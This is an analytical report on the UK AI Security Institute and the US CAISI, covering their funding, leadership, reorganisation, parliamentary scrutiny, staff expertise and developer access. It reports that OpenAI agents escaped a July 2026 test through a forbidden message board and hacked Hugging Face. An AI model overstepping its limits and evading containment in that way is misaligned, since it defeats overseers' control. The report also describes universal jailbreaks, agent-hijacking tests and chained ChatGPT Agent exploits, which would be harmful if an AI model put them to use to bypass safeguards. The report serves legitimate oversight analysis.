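| Year | Money | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £100 million to start the taskforce | One frontier AI researcher in the whole department when Ian Hogarth arrived in June |
| 2024 | Part of the same start-up money | 23 in February; just over 30 in May; 50 to 60 planned by December |
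| 2025 | £200 million at the Spending Review, shared with cyber defence and other work | No figure for the year |
| 2026 | £66 million a year by the summer; £80 million a year according to the head of MI6 in December | More than 100 by the summer |

The Prime Minister's Office gave the £200 million figure in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) but did not say how much of it was for UK AISI. The institute's own funding may account for most of it, since the Spending Review set most day-to-day budgets for three years, and £66 million a year for three years would come to £198 million, but this is a guess based on the arithmetic.

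The 2026 Budget added another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The government hasn't published UK AISI's share of that either, and protecting every school and hospital from hackers could easily use up most of it.

The £80 million figure comes from a December 5 speech by Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6). Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that she compared it with more than £2 trillion of annual spending on AI worldwide. That is about £25,000 for every pound spent on the institute. Much of the £2 trillion goes on data centres and chips, so the total is a poor guide to how much testing the world needs, but it helps explain why the institute can't compete with developers on pay. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's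 AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with attracting top technical people to government despite paying less than companies do. They call its technical staff its most critical asset and warn against giving them too many tasks.

### Six times or eight times the American budget

In published comparisons, UK AISI's budget is usually six to eight times that of the US center. The ratio varies mainly because the center gets money from both Congress and the Technology Modernization Fund, and counting only the money from Congress gives a much larger ratio. The table uses an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound.

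| US center's budget | UK AISI at £66 million ($86 million) | UK AISI at £80 million ($104 million) |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million, from Congress only | 8.6 times | 10.4 times |
| $15 million, including the modernization fund | 5.7 times | 6.9 times |
| $27 million, the White House request for 2027 | 3.2 times | 3.9 times |

At $1.20 to the pound, £66 million would be only about eight times $10 million, so exchange rates account for part of the disagreement. The fairest comparison for 2026 is probably "about six times", because it includes all the money each body could expect in a year. If NIST gave the center less than the $10 million maximum, the true ratio was higher.

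The two budgets don't cover exactly the same things. UK AISI gives some of its money to outside researchers, and the US center has borrowed specialists from the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, whose salaries come out of other budgets, so the gap in testing resources is smaller than the ratio suggests. On the other hand, UK AISI lists its priority access to public supercomputers separately from its £66 million, which makes the gap larger. IFP estimates that the US center needs $84 million a year, almost the same as the British budget at the time. By that standard, UK AISI had about the right amount of money for its long list of tasks, while the US center had less than a fifth of what it needed.

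### Who ran the institute

Oliver Ilott, the institute's founding director, left in 2025 for a promotion to interim director general for AI at DSIT, the institute's parent department. Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025. The institute confirmed his appointment the following month after Transformer asked about it.

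Beaumont had worked in government since 2007. According to his official biography, *Adam Beaumont*, he had led an AI research laboratory and helped manage the response to major terrorist incidents. Transformer wrote that the appointment "appears to cement" the institute's focus on national security. The appointment fitted the new name, and a director from GCHQ would know how to work with people who handle secret material. But the research on alignment and control continued under him.

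The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also became the prime minister's adviser on AI in August 2025. This gave the testers a direct link to the prime minister that CAISI's staff did not have to the president. It also divided Leung's time and meant that the same person was helping to produce the evidence and advising on how to respond to it.

Leung had previously led the governance team at OpenAI, and the government did not treat that as a reason to stop her working with the prime minister. In Washington the following April, White House officials reportedly removed Collin Burns from CAISI because he had worked at Anthropic. Britain had its own dispute over close ties to developers when Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while planning to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. Onwurah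 called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), though her complaint was about ARIA rather than UK AISI.

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were the institute's two directors by November 29, 2026, when they signed the letter to the prime minister. De Zoete had advised Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, on AI in 2023, when the government set up the original taskforce, and was now helping to run the institute under Labour. The institute still listed Beaumont as interim director in mid-2026, and public accounts don't make clear when or why he left.

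UK AISI has therefore changed its director twice since the summer of 2025, which is not especially stable. These changes differed from the American center's in that Ilott moved up to a job overseeing AI policy and Beaumont stayed for most of a year. There was also more continuity in other senior posts. In mid-2026 Hogarth was still chair, three years after he took over the taskforce, while Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist and Chris Summerfield was research director. Between them, Irving and Summerfield had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

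### The breakup of the technology department

Turnover was faster among the ministers overseeing the institute than among its scientists. Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in a reshuffle in September 2025, and Kanishka Narayan became the minister responsible for UK AISI. In July 2026 Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and abolished DSIT within days.

Sunak had created the department three years earlier to give science and technology their own seat in the cabinet. Burnham's ministers argued that technology was not a separate part of the economy and that each department should handle it within its own work. The department also had critics outside the government. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) quotes Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the Institute for Government, who listed low morale, constant restructuring and slow progress among its faults.

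The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published on July 22, and Ball's analysis a week later describe where the work went:

| Department | What it received |
|---|---|
| Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the government | UK AISI, AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | Science and innovation, emerging technologies, and helping the economy adopt AI |
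| Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | Telecoms, online safety, the Government Digital Service and the government's AI incubator |

Burnham also set up an AI Taskforce to direct the government's overall strategy, with support from a prime ministerial adviser. It is separate from the 2023 taskforce that became UK AISI. The new taskforce sits in a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which combines Downing Street with the central parts of the Cabinet Office. Ball says the institute is under the same office, while the official fact sheet says only that responsibility for the institute moved to the Cabinet Office. At the end of November, four months after Burnham announced the end of DSIT, the institute's website still described it as part of that department.

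Narayan kept the AI brief, which gave the institute some continuity. He moved to the Cabinet Office and gained the right to attend cabinet. Burnham replaced all eight Cabinet Office ministers, according to the Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham's government formation*, though one of the replacements, Dan Jarvis, had served there until June.

Ball thought the changes had mainly fragmented AI policy, and he could not tell how much of it Narayan would oversee from day to day. A consultant who works closely with the government told Ball not to expect any work to get done before September or October, while officials found out who they now worked for. Rachel Coldicutt, another technology consultant, said people in the field would need to speak to three times as many officials as before and rebuild their relationships from scratch.

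UK AISI probably suffered less from this than most of DSIT, because it moved as a unit and its main relationships are with developers and other testing bodies. It published its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with CAISI on July 23, one day after the Cabinet Office's announcement. That work must have started before the breakup, so it is weak evidence about the months that followed, but the reorganisation did not stop the testers from finishing it.

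Like the plan to have the US center's leaders report to the White House, the move brings testers closer to the head of government. However, Burnham announced his change publicly, and it is clear which minister is now responsible for the institute, whereas former officials described the American arrangement as informal. Both were executive decisions that a later prime minister or president could reverse.

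### What MPs found about access to models

Parliament became more worried about the institute's powers after several OpenAI agents escaped a test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents got out by communicating through a message board they were not supposed to use. On September 4 Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments from developers were still enough. Later that month Narayan (2026) told another committee chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but did not commit to any.

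On October 13, Byrne's committee first heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then answered questions about how they work with UK AISI. Representatives of the institute appeared last, alongside senior officials. Byrne said afterwards that the officials had admitted the government "has still not decided how or when it will act", according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

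The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, published *Guardrails for growth: AI safety and security* (2026) on November 18. The MPs praised UK AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise and called its work "invaluable". They also identified ten gaps in the law and policy around it. The second was the lack of any statutory power to get access to models.

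UK AISI is not a regulator, and the committee concluded that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a new model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act if the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

In 2024 an earlier group of MPs, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had already reported that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite companies' promises at the November 2023 summit. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the committee asked the next government to name any developers that had refused. Two and a half years later, after two changes of prime minister, the institute still had no legal right to see a model.

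Access alone would not solve the committee's third problem, because the developer would still decide whether to release a model that the institute found could help someone attack a power station. This is why the MPs also listed the lack of agreed risk thresholds and of a power to restrict or halt a release. Officials need a threshold to judge whether a test score is too high. Without the power to stop a release, the government can warn the public but has to rely on persuasion for anything more.

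Two other gaps concerned models that ordinary pre-deployment testing reaches too late or not at all. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, and the July incident happened during a company's own testing. A developer also can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, so the committee wanted stronger safeguards before publication. The remaining gaps were in independent checks on companies' safety claims, evidence before release, incident reporting, compensation for harm and protection for whistleblowers.

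The committee did not think Parliament could fix all this alone. It noted that companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models, and recommended an international convention as well as domestic law. It also argued that the government would need to keep recruiting and paying people with the right skills, because powers would be of little use to an institute whose staff could not test the latest models.

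### The letter of November 29

Eleven days after the committee reported, the institute's directors wrote to Burnham. He received the four-page letter on Sunday, November 29, and quoted from it the next day when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. His office published it that afternoon. The timing suggests that officials prepared the letter with his appearance in mind, though Burnham described weeks of conversations with the institute and others.

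In their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote that companies were now using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were unsure how far it would go, including whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement, a process called recursive self-improvement.

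Their main conclusion was that AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", with potentially serious consequences. They said they believed this but remained "highly uncertain", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, by Byrne (2026). They also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof these methods will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

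The letter is good evidence that the institute's concern about people losing control of AI outlasted the 2025 renaming. Kyle had presented the institute as a defence against criminals and hostile states, and the word "security" seemed to leave that concern out. But loss of control was the subject of the letter's most prominent warning, which the directors could base on research that had continued after the change of name.

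It also shows how closeness to the prime minister can help a testing body. The directors had his attention, and he wanted the public to read their warning. In Washington that summer, by contrast, officials had reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports. But the British institute still depended on the prime minister's goodwill. Burnham chose to publish a letter that supported a cause he had already taken up, and nobody yet knows whether he would publish one that embarrassed him.

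### What the government has done so far

Burnham told the MPs that humans had to remain in control of AI and gave four principles for an international agreement. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing those risks, perhaps while working inside the companies. AI should be used for good purposes and kept from people who would misuse it.

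Byrne welcomed the principles and said they echoed much of his committee's report. They match its recommendations on incident reporting and independent checks fairly closely. But Burnham presented them as the start of an international discussion, while the committee had also asked for changes in British law.

Burnham hopes to turn the principles into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. UK AISI will publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and he has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. He also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and pressed the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on what they were seeing in their own research. The institute is gaining diplomatic work on top of its testing, while outside supporters such as Cavanaugh and Camilleri already worry about overstretching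 its staff.

Burnham's office said he was "offering" companies the institute's help with independent evaluation, which leaves them free to decline. He did not promise the institute a legal right to test models.

In her speech on December 5, Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service, called for independent researchers to have access to advanced models before commercial release, including models with downloadable weights. She compared this with safety checks on aircraft and medicines. The government disagreed the next day, at least in emphasis, when Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests. He argued that Britain could do little on its own because the leading developers are in the United States and China, and that a British law might lead the country to lose access to technology it needs, including for defence.

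This argument is stronger against rules that would delay or block sales than against a duty to let UK AISI run tests, which the leading companies have often allowed voluntarily. Such a duty would still carry some risk. If the White House again asked American companies to withhold their models, as it did in September, a company might have to choose between British law and its own government. It could avoid the choice by not releasing the model in Britain.

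Reynolds's answer probably isn't final. Burnham has left open the possibility of introducing domestic protections before the international talks finish, according to Business Quarter. The government normally has two months to reply to a select committee, so its formal response to *Guardrails for growth* is not due until mid-January 2027.

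## What the changes did to evaluation expertise

The MPs who wanted to give UK AISI a legal right of access also warned that this right would be of little use if the institute's staff could not test the latest models. A government can rewrite a mandate in a day and restore a budget the following year, but new testers need practice on real models before they can tell a weak model from a badly run test.

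### How a testing team loses skill

The most visible loss is the departure of experienced staff. Their software and written instructions remain, but testers learn much of what they know from past failures, including which tasks have faults and which tools a model tends to misuse. Staff needed that kind of knowledge in 2024, when an early version of o1 kept making mistakes in its tool calls.

Nobody counts the potential candidates who never apply, and an agency can fill a vacancy on time but still hire a weaker tester than it would have a year earlier. Staff who stay may also put less effort into skills that the next leader might not want. For example, writing private test questions about biology can take months of work with specialists, and a tester who expects a new director to cancel the project has good reason to develop other skills.

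Tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document the company published with that family of models, reports that most of the hacking challenges OpenAI collected years ago are now too easy to be useful. OpenAI switched to 63 harder ones, but GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in the family, scored 96.7% on those. A team that has lost the people who write new tasks can keep running the old ones, but soon every new model will get nearly full marks.

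Finally, results can stop being comparable over time. CAISI found that scores on its mathematics tests were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied for GLM-5.2. A new team that doesn't know which prompt its predecessors used could mistake a change in the set-up for a change in the models. Replacing a test that is no longer useful also makes old and new results hard to compare, unless evaluators run a few older models on the new test.

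### What research on government turnover has found

Some of the best evidence that political turnover can damage a public service comes from schools in Brazil. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compares municipalities where the mayor's party barely lost an election with those where it barely won. Luck largely decides very close elections, so the two groups should be alike except for the change of party.

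Incoming parties replaced both managers and ordinary workers in several public services. *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption*, an earlier working paper by Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, found that the share of new municipal employees was 11 percentage points higher where a new party took office, with the hiring concentrated in the first few months.

*Political turnover and education quality in Brazil* (American Economic Association, 2022) found that test scores in municipal schools were lower a year after the election, by about 0.08 standard deviations for fourth-graders and 0.05 for eighth-graders. A fall of 0.08 would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 47th. Scores did not fall in local schools that the municipality didn't run, so a weak local economy or another local problem probably didn't cause the drop. *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality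 of Public Services* (Gallegos, 2023) reproduced the main results with only minor computational differences.

American civil servants have more protection from a change of party, and far fewer of them leave. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) used the personnel records of 3.5 million federal employees from 1988 to 2011 to estimate each person's chance of leaving in a given year, allowing for age, occupation, agency, length of service and local unemployment. The data excluded political appointees and the Defense Department.

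They assume that officials care about pay, about what their agency does, and about how much say they have in it. Combining their two equations gives the value of staying as

*u* = *λw* − (1 − *λ*)(1 − *α*)²(*a* − *x*)²,

where *w* is pay and benefits, *λ* is how much the official cares about pay relative to policy, *a* is the policy the president wants, *x* is the policy the official would prefer, and *α* is the official's influence, from 0 to 1. Disagreement and loss of influence make each other worse. An official whose influence falls from 0.5 to zero suffers four times as much from the same disagreement.

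The effect showed up mainly at the top. In a new president's first year, the departure rate in the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of career managers, rose from about 7.7% to 9.3%. That is about 110 extra departures among 7,000 people. The effects add up over three years:

| Conditions over three years | Senior career executives who leave |
|---|---|
| No new president; agency's outlook suits the president; high priority | 19.75% |
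| One of the three years is a new president's first | 21.16% |
| The agency's outlook also clashes with the president's | 23.98% |
| The agency is also a low priority | 25.85% |

Specialists and middle managers in GS-13 to GS-15, the grades just below the Senior Executive Service, were slightly less likely to leave in a president's first year. Bolton and his colleagues suggest that some of them were waiting for their bosses' jobs to open up.

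In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations and found no political cycles in the civil service. The two studies can both be right, because senior executives are such a small part of the workforce that a rise in their departures would barely change the total.

Agencies can also lose expertise when staff stay but stop learning. Richardson (2017), in *The Politicization of Federal Agencies and Its Consequences*, found that concentrating influence among political appointees reduces an agency's expertise, both because staff leave and because those who remain invest less in knowledge. In a later article, Richardson used survey data to show that federal executives who thought their agency was politicized were more likely to leave and less likely to do things that build expertise. The data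 probably came from the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions' *Survey on the Future of Government Service* (2015), which had 3,551 responses.

Executives who disagreed with their political bosses were also more likely to call the agency politicized. Some of them may have lost interest in the job because of the disagreement itself, so the survey is weaker evidence of cause than the Brazilian elections.

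### Why anyone builds expertise in government

*Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) presents a mathematical model of why an official would bother to become an expert. The model has two periods and two kinds of official: "zealots", who care about policy, and "slackers", who care only about material rewards. The legislature first decides how much freedom to give the official. The official then chooses whether to put in the effort to become an expert, makes a policy decision, and decides whether to stay. An official who wants to stay keeps the job with probability *p*.

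Much of this expertise is worth less outside the job, so an official who loses the post loses part of the investment. In simplified form, an official invests only if

*V*₁ + *pV*₂ > *c*,

where *c* is the cost of learning and *V*₁ and *V*₂ are what the official gains in each period from using the knowledge to shape policy. Suppose learning costs 10 and brings a gain of 6 in each period. With a 90% chance of keeping the job, the expected gain is 11.4 and the investment pays. At 50% it is 9, and the official is better off not learning.

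Gailmard and Patty conclude that a government can't have experts who are indifferent to policy. Slackers, their term for officials who don't care about policy, gain nothing from shaping it, so they never develop expertise. Zealots, who do care, develop it only if they have both a secure job and real freedom to use what they know.

### What carries over to a few dozen specialists

Most of these numbers don't apply to a body as small as the US center. In a team of 40, an extra 1.6% of staff leaving in a president's first year is less than one person. Even the full three-year effect for senior executives would be two or three people. It matters much more who leaves, because one person may be the only one who understands a set of biology tests.

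Most AI testers are probably closer in rank to the middle grades than to senior executives, and the middle grades in Bolton's data hardly reacted to past elections. But the data end in 2011, long before the mass dismissals of 2025, and many of US AISI's testers were still on probation. AI was also a high priority for the new president, which is associated with fewer departures in Bolton's data. However, the president's officials distrusted the institute's original purpose, which is associated with more departures.

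The Brazilian result is a reason to worry about replacing staff wholesale. That didn't happen at the US center, where the reported dismissals of early 2025 did not include technical staff. The center's repeated changes of leadership were closer to the Brazilian pattern, but losing a director disrupts testing less than losing teachers disrupts a school, because testers can still run a planned evaluation without a permanent director.

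Gailmard and Patty's model needs the most adjustment, because AI companies pay well for much of what a tester knows. They write that the wider labour market already rewards people for learning portable skills. Government testers will therefore keep learning how to get AI systems to perform at their best, whatever the White House does. The skills at risk are those with little value elsewhere, such as designing tests around secret intelligence, working with the nuclear and intelligence agencies, and keeping records that allow fair comparisons between rival companies. Testers who fear losing their jobs will concentrate on the portable skills, which also make it easier to leave.

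The model's point about zealots applies well, however. Someone who turns down a company's salary to test AI systems for the government probably cares a lot about the risks of AI. An administration that treats concern about AI safety as a political position will then distrust many of the people who are most willing to do the work and whom it most needs to become experts.

Moynihan argues in *What research tells us about politicization and state capacity* that the damage can outlast the government that caused it. Public servants accept certain disadvantages in return for secure jobs and the freedom to do useful work. Once a government has broken that bargain, recruits have little reason to trust the next government that offers it. Moynihan is a fierce critic of the 2025 cuts, but the argument would apply to any party that had made similar ones.

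### An illustration of the delay

A hypothetical example can show how long a staffing shock lasts. Suppose a team has 40 proficient testers and loses 35% of them in one year, with no hiring, leaving 26. Departures then fall to 15% a year, and the agency fills every vacancy. Recruits who stay become proficient at the end of the year after they join.

| End of year | Proficient testers | Recruits still learning | Total staff |
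|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cuts | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 26 | 0 | 26 |
| 2 | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| 3 | 34 | 6 | 40 |

In the second year 15% of the remaining 26 leave, which leaves 22 proficient testers and 18 recruits who are not yet proficient. In the third year 15% of all 40 leave, and the other 34 are by then proficient. After that the team stays at 34 proficient testers and six learners, because new recruits replace the 15% who leave each year.

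The low point comes a year after the cuts end, when headcount is already back to 40. A minister looking only at headcount would think the team had recovered just when it was least able to test a model. Training also takes up experienced staff's time, and in the second year there are almost as many learners as people to teach them. If recruits needed one more year to become proficient, the low point would be 19, at the end of the third year.

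A good report published soon after many staff leave is therefore weak evidence that the departures did not harm the team. None of this describes what happened at US AISI, which never published its headcount and may have lost no testers in the dismissals.

### Evidence that CAISI kept its skills

CAISI's July 2026 report on GLM-5.2, published well over a year after the dismissals, is the best public evidence against the claim that the center has lost its expertise. The center's staff had built HijackEval, a private test of agent hijacking that uses invented emails, calendar entries and documents. They tried 31 publicly known attacks, chose the best ones on practice data and then tested those on separate data. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

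CAISI's staff had also built a system that automatically searches for attacks tailored to a particular model. GLM-5.2 held out against these attacks longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed models. A less skilled team might have stopped after the earlier tests and called the model secure.

The evaluators also checked that they were running GLM-5.2 properly by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks. To keep new models comparable with old ones, they retained scores from older tests, including several from the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation, in the calculation behind their timeline of AI progress. This would have been difficult if the team had lost its records.

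The biology tests in the report are less informative. They measure whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct. In 2024, US AISI compared a model's biology answers with those of human experts. CAISI may still do such work and keep it confidential, so its absence from the report is weak evidence about whether CAISI has lost expertise.

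In July, Transformer wrote that CAISI's technical staff were widely considered among the strongest in Washington. Paul Christiano was still there then but left in August. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News said that by November the center had "experienced departures", but it gave no number. The argument that CAISI kept its expertise because it kept its staff is therefore much weaker for the end of 2026 than for the summer.

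The effect on recruitment is harder to judge. Frazier had warned that job insecurity would put AI experts off government work, but Collin Burns was still willing to become director in April 2026. His removal after four days probably discouraged other AI experts more than the dismissals had, because it singled out one of their peers.

### Who gets the credit in developers' documents

The main evidence that expertise has eroded comes from the documents that companies publish with new models. Transformer wrote in July that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. It added that the British institute routinely finds weaknesses that other government agencies miss.

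The GPT-5.6 card largely supports the first claim. It has four sections on UK AISI's work, covering hacking ability, alignment, how well people can monitor the model's reasoning, and safeguards. Its table of contents lists no section on CAISI's work, and the tests of hacking ability include none either.

The card reports that in UK AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95% of expert-level hacking challenges, compared with 85% for GPT-5.5, though the margins of error overlap. Sol also completed the 32-step network attack used to test Kimi K3 in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 7% of the time, so this evidence is useful but not conclusive.

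The safeguards results were more worrying. In every round of testing, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests, meaning jailbreaks that work on many different forbidden requests with little change. Its staff often needed only hours to develop one. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI helped UK AISI's testers find jailbreaks by letting them read the reasoning of the system that checks for unsafe answers, see the exact wording of its rules and learn at once how it had classified each attempt. A team without that access, however skilled, would probably have found fewer.

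OpenAI's April 2026 card for its previous model, GPT-5.5, included a section on CAISI's tests of hacking ability next to one on UK AISI's. About three months later, the GPT-5.6 card no longer listed CAISI. CAISI could have lost a few important people in that time, but its staff were clearly still able to run difficult hacking tests, since its detailed report on GLM-5.2 is dated July 8, one day before the GPT-5.6 card.

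A more likely explanation is that something else changed between April and July. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports, and the government was deciding whether OpenAI could release GPT-5.6. OpenAI or CAISI may have thought it unwise to publish CAISI's findings then. Nobody has confirmed this, and the reported order applied to CAISI's own reports, not developers' reports.

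For Mythos and Fable, the claim rests on Transformer's reading of Anthropic's system card. Even if that reading is right, CAISI may have found something it wasn't credited for. In June, it had reportedly judged Anthropic's first fix for the jailbreak inadequate. Showing that CAISI overlooked a vulnerability would require evidence that it tested the same safeguards with the same access and missed it. The documents show only that UK AISI's findings reach the public far more often than CAISI's.

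### What a more stable team produced

On December 1, 2026, UK AISI published the results of a new and much harder hacking test called Zero Energy. The test is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. Builders of earlier ranges often left a way in on purpose. According to the abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy's builders planted no such route and reviewed the network's security as a real company might, so the model had to find its own way in.

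*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. UK AISI wrote in a blog post that GPT-6 Astra had also succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. UK AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public could not expect the same results from the versions they use. The network also had no active defenders, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models more initial access than the testers intended.

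A team can do this kind of work when it keeps its people and records. In July, UK AISI reported GPT-5.6 Sol's results on two easier ranges. One was the 32-step attack, and the other was about as difficult overall but added protections such as antivirus software on every machine. By December, it had a harder network and had run Sol on it for comparison. Sol failed where the newer models succeeded, so readers could see how much had changed in a few months.

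OpenAI makes a similar point in the GPT-5.6 card about the private companies that look for jailbreaks in its models. Companies that have worked with OpenAI over many launches don't have to start from scratch each time, and they improve their attack methods over time.

Zero Energy also shows that expertise goes out of date quickly even without political change, so a team that only kept its existing skills would fall behind. UK AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). If its hardest test is already too easy, the institute has to build another one to measure the next improvement.

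The British institute was not perfectly stable either. It had changed directors, and its parent department had broken up in July. Its staff still delivered a demanding piece of research a few months later, so a reorganisation need not stop the work if the institute keeps its scientists, funding and access to models.

### Why the cause is hard to isolate

According to Transformer, UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, so it should produce more even without political interference in CAISI's work. UK AISI was also further along in late 2024, before the change of president. Attributing the whole gap between them in 2026 to American politics would therefore overstate the effect of politics on CAISI.

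A fairer comparison would measure how much each team's skills changed after January 2025. That would require regular figures on experienced staff, new tests and errors found, which neither body has published. This comparison also has only one American center and one British institute, which differed from the start, whereas the researchers in Brazil could compare many municipalities with a group of unaffected schools.

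Pay is another explanation for departures. Frazier noted that Lynne Parker, an AI official in Trump's first term, had warned of a shortage of AI talent in government and complained that private laboratories lured experts away with much higher wages. Bolton and his colleagues found that a difference of five percentage points in local unemployment changed departure rates by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. The top of that range is nearly as large as the effect of a new president on senior executives' departure rates. AI companies' demand for testers has probably given the US center's staff a stronger incentive to leave than ordinary changes in unemployment gave other civil servants, and it gives UK AISI's staff a reason to leave too.

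The limits on publication also hide evidence of the staff's expertise. If the center publishes no report on an American model, its staff may have been unable to do the work, or they may have done it well and sent it to officials who kept it secret. The choice of subjects has a similar effect, because an office told to study Chinese models will produce its best public work on those models, and outsiders can't tell how good its tests of unreleased American models are.

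The evidence fits a moderate loss of expertise better than a collapse. CAISI was still doing skilled and careful work in the summer of 2026, and it published another hacking assessment in September, after Christiano had left. Its lack of growth may matter more than the expertise it lost. CAISI remained small and spent much of its time without a permanent director, while the British institute built a technical staff of more than 100.

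Departures in the second half of 2026 may not have had their full effect yet. If the delay is similar to the one in the illustration, the center could be weakest in 2027, when more capable models will need testing. The public might not notice, because most of the center's work on American models is confidential.

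## What the changes did to developers' trust and model access

Even a fully staffed US center can test an unreleased American model only if the developer provides access. The same is true of UK AISI, so both bodies need companies to show them products that competitors and hackers want to see.

### What a developer has to trust a tester to do

A developer that gives a government access to its model for testing needs the testers to keep its secrets, including how its safeguards work and which attacks get past them. It needs them to find real flaws, because false alarms waste engineers' time and missed flaws give the company false confidence, and to report their findings early enough to fix problems before release. The developer also needs officials not to use the results for unrelated political purposes, such as pressuring a company in a dispute over military contracts.

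Testers can largely ensure secrecy, accuracy and speed through their own work, but they can't control what a minister or president does with their findings. A change of government can therefore damage developers' trust even if every tester stays.

Developers face what economists and political scientists call a problem of credible commitment. An official may sincerely promise to use test results only to make AI more secure, but the developer hands over its model before learning whether the government will keep that promise. By then the official may have been replaced, and a successor can change the purpose of a voluntary agreement without breaking any law.

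Suppose a developer gains *b* from a test, in flaws found and fixed, and would lose *L* if officials later used the results against it. If the chance of that is *q*, the test is worthwhile only when

*b* > *qL*.

If the loss is ten times the gain, the developer should refuse once *q* exceeds 10%. A 5% annual risk would be acceptable for information that stays sensitive for one year, but not for information that stays sensitive for three years, because the total risk would then be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

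The design of a company's safeguards may matter for years, whereas a jailbreak soon loses its value once the model is withdrawn. A developer that worries about the next director might therefore keep providing its models for testing but share fewer internal documents. Lost trust would then limit what testers could see long before anyone cancelled an agreement.

Developers have more reason to trust the government's promises when the government would lose something by breaking them. The 2024 agreements weren't legally binding, so the main consequence of breaking them would be losing access to the next model. That gives testers a strong reason to behave well, but it has less effect on a White House official who wants something else from the company and doesn't need the test results.

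### The 2024 agreements and the joint work of 2025

When OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements in August 2024, NIST said the tests would build on President Biden's executive order on AI and on companies' voluntary commitments to his administration. President Trump revoked the order less than five months later. This removed part of the agreements' stated purpose, but both companies kept working with the institute.

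On September 12, 2025, each company published an account of that work. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a security test of ChatGPT Agent, which browses websites and uses a computer for its user. Early access helped CAISI's testers learn how the product worked, and they attacked it after its release in July.

The testers found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, using the agent itself to help find them. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. The testers first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless, but when they combined the flaws with agent hijacking, the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report.

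UK AISI had been testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse since May. OpenAI gave UK AISI's testers access to unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, internal policies on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI supplied more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

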